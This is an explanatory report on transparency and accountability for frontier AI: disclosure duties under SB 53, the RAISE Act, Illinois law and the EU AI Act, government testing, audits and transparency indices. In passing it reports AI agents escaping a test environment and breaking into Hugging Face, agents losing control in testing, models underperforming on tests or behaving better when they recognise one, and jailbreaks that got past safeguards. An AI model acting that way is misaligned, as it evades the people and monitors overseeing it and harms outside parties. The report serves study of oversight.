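# Transparency and accountability arrangements for frontier AI: disclosure, government testing and independent audits

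## Who holds the information and why outsiders want to check it

Transparency and accountability arrangements for frontier AI are the laws, agreements and contracts that let people outside an AI company learn how dangerous its models are and check the company's claims about them. Some require companies to publish safety documents or report serious incidents. Others let a government test a model before release, or bring in an outside assessor to examine the model and its developer.

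A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as frontier while its performance on a broad range of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best, so a model leaves the frontier as its rivals improve. US state laws instead cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). A regulator can apply this threshold without running any tests, but it follows danger only loosely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can now make a model more capable by giving it more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold does not count.

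Very few organisations can afford to build a frontier AI model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of training one at hundreds of millions of dollars, rising about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Of the notable AI models of 2024, 64.5% came from the United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and 24.2% came from China. A university that doubts a company's account of how it trained a model cannot afford to train the model again to check.

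### What only the company knows

The developer knows what data went into the model, what went wrong during training and how the model scored on internal tests. Companies usually keep these details private, though they bear directly on how dangerous a model is. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from learning about biological threats, so a list of what a company filtered out would be evidence about what its model can do. The developer also knows which staff or customers may use versions with fewer safeguards, and how well it guards the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy.

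The gap between what companies and outsiders know is widest for models that a company uses but has not released. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that run much of their own research through AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were working on its research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. The reports that companies publish with new models leave out this internal use because each covers a single model at its public release. Outsiders depend on figures that each company volunteers in its own units, and have to infer the rest.

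Anthropic, for example, gave no total for its agents' activity, but it reported that its automatic monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week, and that staff read about 50 of those. From the first two figures, Pistillo and colleagues estimated a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, which means people read at most one in a million. The estimate covers only one internal platform, and outsiders could not have made it if Anthropic had withheld any of the three numbers.

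Incidents are just as hard for outsiders to see. In one case that OpenAI chose to disclose, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began looking at it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. The agent was working inside the company, so outsiders could not have found the incident by testing OpenAI's public products.

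### What each party wants and fears

Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasons for withholding information about models in internal use. From figures on how a company divides its computing power, competitors can infer that a new training run is under way, long before release. If they learn that a company has moved more of that power to internal research, they may speed up their own work. A detailed account of safeguards helps anyone trying to get round them, possibly including the model itself. Companies also fear embarrassment, since one that admits its models work with little supervision can expect trouble from the public and from regulators. When a company withholds information, outsiders cannot tell whether it did so for security or to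 avoid embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators or assessors in confidence. This protects the secrets, but the public then has to trust the regulators or assessors who saw them.

Outside review can also benefit the companies. Brundage and colleagues expect it to catch faults before they become expensive, reassure cautious customers and perhaps help a company defend itself in court. But a company that pays for a thorough review competes with others that make the same safety claims while spending less, which is one reason to doubt that such reviews will become common if they are voluntary.

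Governments want to know whether the public is at risk and whether to step in. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also argues for disclosure partly because governments that buy AI services need the information for their own due diligence. Rules based on thin evidence may be ineffective or harmful, but the harm from AI may happen while governments wait for firmer evidence. Many governments also lack the staff. Brundage and colleagues doubt that public agencies can hire and keep enough specialists, and would prefer private auditors under public supervision. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a stake in private auditing.

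University researchers want to test companies' claims and publish what they find. They can study a public product without permission, but they usually have only the access any customer has. They may therefore report that the public model is sound and miss faults in a version they never test.

Independent assessors get deeper access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the non-profit METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Assessors want that kind of access and the freedom to publish afterwards, and they have to get both from the company they are examining. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says auditors need above all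 to talk to staff, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. He also says that auditors who get a desk at the company and go for drinks with its employees find it hard to criticise their new friends. Companies also have the right to redact parts of the result. Pistillo and colleagues, who work for Apollo Research and want independent checks on companies' reports, say the most extensive independent assessment so far was published without most of its decisive evidence.

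### Four ways to check one claim

If a company says its new model does not give dangerous help with biological weapons, the claim could be true because the model does not know enough to help or because safeguards stop it from answering. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. For those models, the claim depends on the safeguards working, because the company cannot show that the model lacks the knowledge.

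**Disclosure** means that the company gives information about itself to the public or to an authority. Here it might include the claim, the tests it ran and the scores in its transparency report, the document it publishes when it releases a model. Readers can then compare the claim with later events, but they still do not know whether it is true. The report will also be incomplete on this subject, because companies withhold details that could teach someone how to use a model to make a weapon.

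**Evaluation** means measuring what a model does or how the organisation running it behaves. Company staff or outsiders might question the model on dangerous biology, try to trick it past its safeguards, or compare how far novices get with and without its help. If the model gives dangerous instructions, the biological claim is false. If it doesn't, the testers have learned that this version resisted these attempts. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which putting a harmful request in the past tense got past a model's safety training, and others in which models performed below their ability on tests. A good evaluation can therefore refute the claim far more firmly than it can support it.

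An **audit** is an assessment by an outside body that uses non-public information to check a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard. The auditor would start from a claim and ask for the records behind it. The auditor would check whether the company tested the version it released or an earlier one, whether it switched off the safeguards when it measured what the model knows, and whether it left out a bad result. Other checks would cover whether some customers use a version that answers freely, and whether a thief could take the weights and strip the safeguards off. The claim can fail on any of these points even if every published score is correct. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one part of a company properly and treating the result as a verdict on the whole. The assurance level, which is how much confidence the auditor's answer deserves,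 depends on access, time and methods.

In **certification**, a recognised body declares that a product or company meets a standard, so that other people can rely on the result without examining the evidence themselves. Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation, does this for consumer products, and aviation authorities approve aircraft designs. A certificate for the biological claim would let a ministry buy the model without first hiring a biologist. The certificate would only be as reliable as the standard behind it, and in September 2026 Krywko found no agreed standard even for what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves. It would also go out of date quickly, since companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as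 a warning, because the authorities had left too much of the certification to the manufacturer.

### From information to less harm

A published test result does not stop anyone from making a weapon. For transparency to reduce harm, a chain of six things has to happen:

1. Someone produces the information.
2. The information is true.
3. It reaches a person who is able to act on it.
4. That person acts.
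5. The company changes what it does.
6. Harm falls as a result.

Each link can fail, and later sections examine them. Sometimes the chain never starts. For example, Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of whether a company's human reviewers catch what its automatic monitors miss. The second link fails if a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, and the third fails if information is redacted. An official may read an alarming report but have neither the staff nor the legal power to respond, and a company may respond with only a new policy document. Even if one company makes a real improvement, a would-be attacker may just use another company's model. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold only about a quarter of the time.

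Outside testing does sometimes lead companies to improve their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's testing centre CAISI, non-public versions of the filters that guard their models. The testers found several ways past the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards across many topics, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. Nobody can say whether this prevented an attack, and Bengio and colleagues find that evidence on the real-world effect of AI risk management is limited in general.

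The prospect of an audit may also reduce harm, even if no outsider reads the company's information. Brundage and colleagues hope that a company expecting an inspection will fix problems before the inspectors arrive, and Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit. This effect would be hard to confirm or rule out because it would leave little trace in the audit's findings.

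### From voluntary commitments to law

In July 2023 the US government secured voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies would test their models for biological, cyber and other dangers, partly with outside experts; share information about risks with one another and with governments; protect unreleased model weights; and reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They would also help users recognise AI-made sound and images; publish a report on every significant new model, including its safety tests; prioritise research on bias, privacy and other risks to society; and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including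 GPT-4. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that the text did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them to account. Eight more companies had joined by September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

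The next round came at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed up, including Zhipu of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) has the full list. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk became intolerable, and the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies also promised to be open about how they did this, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The text did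 not name anyone outside the companies to judge when that exception applied. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. California and New York then wrote frameworks and transparency reports into law with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, while companies that signed the European Union's code of practice agreed to send reports on their models to the EU's AI Office. By November 2026, the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require frameworks nationwide, was before the US Congress.

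## What companies must publish or report under the law

Three US states have passed similar disclosure laws for frontier AI, based on the same template. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and its duties begin in stages in 2027 and 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models nationwide. The European Union's AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, covers more companies than the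 state laws and allows much larger fines.

### Which companies the laws cover

All three states start from a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The total includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) and any other material change to the model. Under the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model and has used or "intends to use" computing power above the threshold to do so. A company can therefore become a frontier developer before its training run reaches the threshold.

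Companies that only use, license or host another developer's model, or build applications on it, are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It is harder to classify a company that further trains someone else's open model. California's definition refers to the computing power the developer itself has used. If a company adds 2×10^25 operations to a rival's 9×10^25, the finished model is over the threshold, but the company seems not to be covered by the law.

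A frontier developer counts as large if its annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large developers face the heavier duties and the laws' main penalties. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to the state's bill to avoid overburdening startups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. New York's original version had no revenue threshold. It applied to models that had used more than 10^26 operations and had cost more than $100 million in computing power, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

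A company can estimate how much computing power it will use to train a model before it starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. But outsiders cannot easily check the figure, and it is only a rough guide to danger. Revenue is easier to check, at least for companies that publish accounts, but it is a worse guide, because a laboratory funded by investors rather than revenue could train one of the most capable models and still avoid most of the duties.

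California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company or model falls under the law. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass any new threshold.

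### The framework a large developer must publish

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework describes how the company deals with catastrophic risk. The state laws define this narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The framework does not have to cover harm that falls outside this definition, such as a chatbot encouraging one person's suicide.

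The framework must cover ten subjects. Four of them concern the danger directly:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards that the company applies as a result
- the review that takes place before the company releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- the risks from internal use, including a model that gets round its overseers

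The other six are the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, incident response, internal governance, the use of recognised standards, and how the company updates the framework.

SB 53 lets each company set its own danger thresholds, choose its own tests and decide whether to release a model that fails them. A company's Seoul promise to hold back a model with intolerable risk becomes enforceable under SB 53 only if the company repeats it in its framework. The California and New York provisions on outside assessors also only require a company to describe what it does, which is why *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls them a "self-described policy commitment".

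New York requires slightly more than California. California requires a framework that describes how the company "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires one that describes "in detail" how the company "handles" it. Illinois uses California's wording, but its framework requirement does not start until 1 January 2028.

Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year and may change them at any time. After a material change, a company has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. On a plain reading of the law, a company could loosen one of its rules, release a model under the looser rule, and wait up to 30 days after the change to tell the public.

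### What must accompany a release

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A smaller developer can meet the duty with this information alone, none of which shows how dangerous the model is.

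Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can include these in the system card they already publish. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the summaries in machine-readable form, to make the claims easier to verify. But a summary in any format leaves out most of what an expert would need to check a result, such as the full set of test questions or the model's answers.

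Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 includes no routine check on whether the redactions were necessary.

A company must publish a report when it makes a model available to others. It doesn't have to publish one for a model that only its own staff and agents use, or one it lends to an outsider mainly for testing. Outsiders already know least about these models, and the state laws cover them through private reports to the authorities.

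### What goes to the state in confidence

In California, large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They submit these through a secure portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. All frontier developers use the same portal to report critical safety incidents, and members of the public can use it to report them too. The state's public records law does not apply to the companies' summaries or incident reports, and only officials who need the information may see them.

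Companies normally send the summaries every three months. In California, a company may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it informs the office in writing. New York and Illinois require the state to agree to the alternative. A company must summarize any assessment it has made, so one that makes few assessments will have little to report.

New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a statement with their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. The statements will give officials in both states a list of the companies they oversee. A large developer cannot legally build or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement. Illinois can charge $1,000 a day for failing to file and must publish a list of the companies that have filed.

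Companies resist public disclosure most strongly when it concerns how they build their models. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a different law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that it violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. SB 53 avoids much of this conflict by allowing redactions and keeping reports on internal use private. Charnock and colleagues recommended giving summaries to the public and details to regulators. Under SB 53, however, only the regulator receives reports on internal use, and those reports are summaries.

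### One company at two levels of revenue

Suppose a company trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and then uses another 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning. After the first stage, the model is below the threshold, and the company could release it without a transparency report in any of the three states. The second stage brings the total to 1.1×10^26, so the improved version is a frontier model. If the company had used only 1×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would have been 9×10^25 and none of the state duties would have applied.

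The company has revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027. Because the laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, it is a smaller frontier developer throughout 2027 and becomes a large one on 1 January 2028. A company with the same revenue and a high-revenue parent would be large from the start, because affiliates' revenue counts too. The table shows the years in which each duty applies if the company operates in all three states.

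| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report at each release | 2027 and 2028 | 2027 and 2028 | 2027 and 2028 |
| No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | 2027 and 2028 | 2027 and 2028 | 2027 and 2028 |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | 2027 and 2028 | 2027 and 2028 | 2027 and 2028 |
| Published framework, which the company must follow | 2028 only | 2028 only | 2028 only |
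| Risk assessments and results in the transparency report | 2028 only | 2028 only | 2028 only, machine-readable |
| Confidential summaries on internal use | 2028 only | 2028 only | 2028 only |
| Ownership statement and fees | None | 2028 only, renewed every two years | 2028 only, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the duties above, other than the ownership statement | None in 2027; $1 million per violation in 2028 | None in 2027; $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, in 2028 | None in 2027; $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, in 2028 |

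Only Illinois will also require an annual independent audit. In 2027 the company in the last row will have legal duties in all three states, but the penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. If it published no transparency report, or lied about the model's dangers, the attorneys general would have to find another law to use against it.

### The European Union's duties

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 51 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the company's revenue. The company in the example would have passed this threshold during its first stage of training and would have had two weeks to notify the European Commission. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington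 think tank CSIS that covers the period up to June 2026, finds that governments agree on the broad outline of frontier AI rules but disagree on definitions and scope.

Providers of general-purpose models must generally keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, and give information to companies that build on their models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A company must reduce these risks whatever it has written in its own documents, whereas in the three states it has to take only the safety measures it promises in its framework.

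The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers companies one way to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and other groups. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter write their own frameworks, as in California, but the code requires them to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They send the AI Office the framework and a report on each model, and the code calls for outside evaluation in some cases. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. European officials therefore receive much fuller documents than Californian officials do, but the public is not guaranteed to see more. Signing is voluntary, though companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in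 some other way. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The Act as adopted in 2024 gave companies a year to adjust before enforcement began. Their duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

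### How much a violation costs

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to the limits in the table.

These maximum penalties are tiny for the biggest companies and far heavier, relative to revenue, for a company that has only just become large. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing, or about $128,000 a minute. California's $1 million maximum equals about eight minutes of that revenue, and the $3 million maximum for a repeated violation elsewhere equals about 23 minutes. For the company in the example, with revenue of $600 million a year, $1 million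 equals about 15 hours of revenue.

The limits apply to each violation, but the statutes do not explain how to count violations. A defective framework might count as one violation, or as a separate violation for each model the company releases under it. Even a hundred violations at $1 million each would cost Anthropic only about 13 hours of revenue. In the EU, a company that earned $17 billion a quarter for a year could be fined about $2 billion.

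State penalties of this size are unlikely to change a company's decision about releasing a valuable model. A lawsuit might still worry the company, because the state could seek internal records and a judgment could alarm customers and investors. Those risks depend on whether the attorney general is willing to sue and can find out enough to do so.

### Enforcement since January 2026

An early accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new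 AI safety law* that the group alleged OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read its framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

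The facts were uncertain, as was the rule's wording. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world in tests of completing tasks autonomously. Outsiders could read the rule and OpenAI's conclusion, but they could not inspect the evidence for that conclusion.

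SB 53 gives a company a defence if it made a misleading statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, but it gives no such defence to a company that breaks its framework. If OpenAI honestly misread its own rule, that could excuse what it told the public about compliance, but it would not excuse releasing the model without safeguards that the rule required. A court would first have to decide what the rule meant. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

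California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a cyberattack. That July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accused the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

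The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The choice makes sense because Attorney General Rob Bonta is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, while SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

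The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. According to the complaint, the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This is one side's account, and no court has decided the case. If it is accurate, California's lawyers were still struggling to learn basic facts more than ten months after SB 53 took effect.

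### Whether companies should write their own standards

California lets companies write their own frameworks, following a principle that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called "trust but verify". The fullest defence of this principle is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It argues that AI changes faster than legislation, so detailed rules could lock in methods that soon stop working. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence. Officials can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules.

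After working on the report, some of its contributors moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives companies' reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The argument about expertise is still a good one, because a state that had fixed a list of required tests in 2025 would already be enforcing some that are no longer useful for testing the best models.

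The law does much less to help the state verify what companies report. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of SB 53 supports the objection. Officials receive summaries and incident reports, but the Act does not let them inspect a company, test its models or demand the full assessment behind a summary. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began when a watchdog group read public documents, and in the Hugging Face case the attorney general had to use subpoenas.

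Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, raised a different problem with SB 53, which is that a company can adopt whatever safety plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. One company might promise to delay any release until outside testers have finished, while another promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. If both release a model before the testing is complete, only the first has clearly broken its framework. The law thus exposes the company that made the stronger promise to a penalty, which gives its lawyers a reason to recommend a vaguer one next time.

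Publication partly counteracts this. Customers and journalists can compare the two frameworks, and a company that weakens a promise has to explain itself in public. Outsiders can also hold a company to a precise promise. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published a rule specific enough to argue about.

The states could reduce the advantage of vague frameworks by requiring detail. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide how detailed frameworks must be, but SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no general power to settle this by regulation. New York is better placed because its law already requires detail, has a section on rulemaking authority, and penalizes a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". From January 2027, New York's attorney general could argue that a vague framework is itself a violation.

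## What university researchers can check

University researchers can't force an AI company to hand over documents, so much of their checking starts with what companies have published. They can count what a company discloses, compare it with what the company promised, and publish the result without anyone's permission. Testing the models is harder because researchers need accounts that the company can close. Studying how a product affects its users usually requires data that only the company holds.

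### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

One of the few such counts that researchers repeat is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly from Stanford University since October 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build other products. The Index scores each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, divide the indicators into three groups:

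- 34 on what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and cost
- 30 on the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and the tests for them
- 36 on what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules

The team asks each company to write a report covering all 100 indicators. In 2025 it contacted 23 companies and seven agreed. The team wrote the reports for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public information. An AI agent searched the same sources. On average, it found material that people had missed for 13 indicators per company, and people found material that it had missed for eight. The agent also returned documents that only looked relevant, so people had to check what it found. Two team members then scored each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest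 by discussion.

Companies see their scores before publication and can respond. They may point out a mistake or disclose more to earn the point, so the Index causes some of the disclosure it measures. In 2025, these responses raised the average score by 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19.

The average score was 37 in October 2023. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) applied the same 100 indicators to 14 developers six months later, and the average rose to 58. In December 2025 the average fell to 40.69 for 13 companies. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the French developer Mistral's from 55 to 18.

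Several of the weakest answers concern safety testing. Of the 13 companies, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM gave outsiders enough detail to repeat the tests. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

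Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's website for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to write reports, compared with 30% in 2025. The December 2025 edition is the latest on the site.

### How far transparency really fell

The fall from 58 to about 41 exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because a company that published the same information in both years could have lost points. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, nine were unchanged, and the team made the other 36 by altering, splitting or merging older ones. The team also raised its standards. A company could previously earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but to earn it now, the company must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

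The list of companies changed too. The published scores of the nine companies in both editions fell by an average of only five or six points, so about two-thirds of the 17-point fall comes from the change in the list. The four companies that the team scored for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

Mistral's fall in score is particularly hard to interpret. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024, but the Index team wrote the 2025 one. The team's reports score about half as much on average as reports by companies, which can reveal facts no outsider could find. Mistral's flagship had also changed from a model anyone could download to one the company kept private. Meta wrote its own report in both years, so a change of author can't explain its fall.

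The best evidence that companies became more secretive comes from questions the team asked in both years. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and gave no answer in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 and then stopped. Meta published a technical report for its Llama 2 model but none for Llama 4. These cases show that some companies withdrew information, but too few questions stayed the same to quantify the trend reliably.

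### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a similar method to check whether companies had kept the eight commitments they began making in July 2023. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of each. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple, which signed a year after the first group, to 83% for OpenAI.

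The two scorers agreed on only 75.6% of their 480 initial decisions, which the paper largely attributes to the vague wording of the promises. Companies had promised to protect children, for example, without saying how. Meta earned the point for child protection by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies earned full scores for marking AI-made sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

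Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, and the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure. A zero doesn't show that a company's security was weak, because the companies had promised to protect the weights but not to publish how. When Wan and colleagues later studied the same subject, eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures against theft, partly because the Index had prompted some of them. Some of the earlier zeros may therefore have reflected a lack of disclosure rather than poor security.

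The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because a company might have taken the same steps without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that six months after making such commitments, companies report what they did to fulfil each one, and in particular what they would not have done otherwise.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks experts to judge companies' safety practices as well as their openness. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. The Institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighting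 the indicators as they saw fit, and the Institute averaged the grades.

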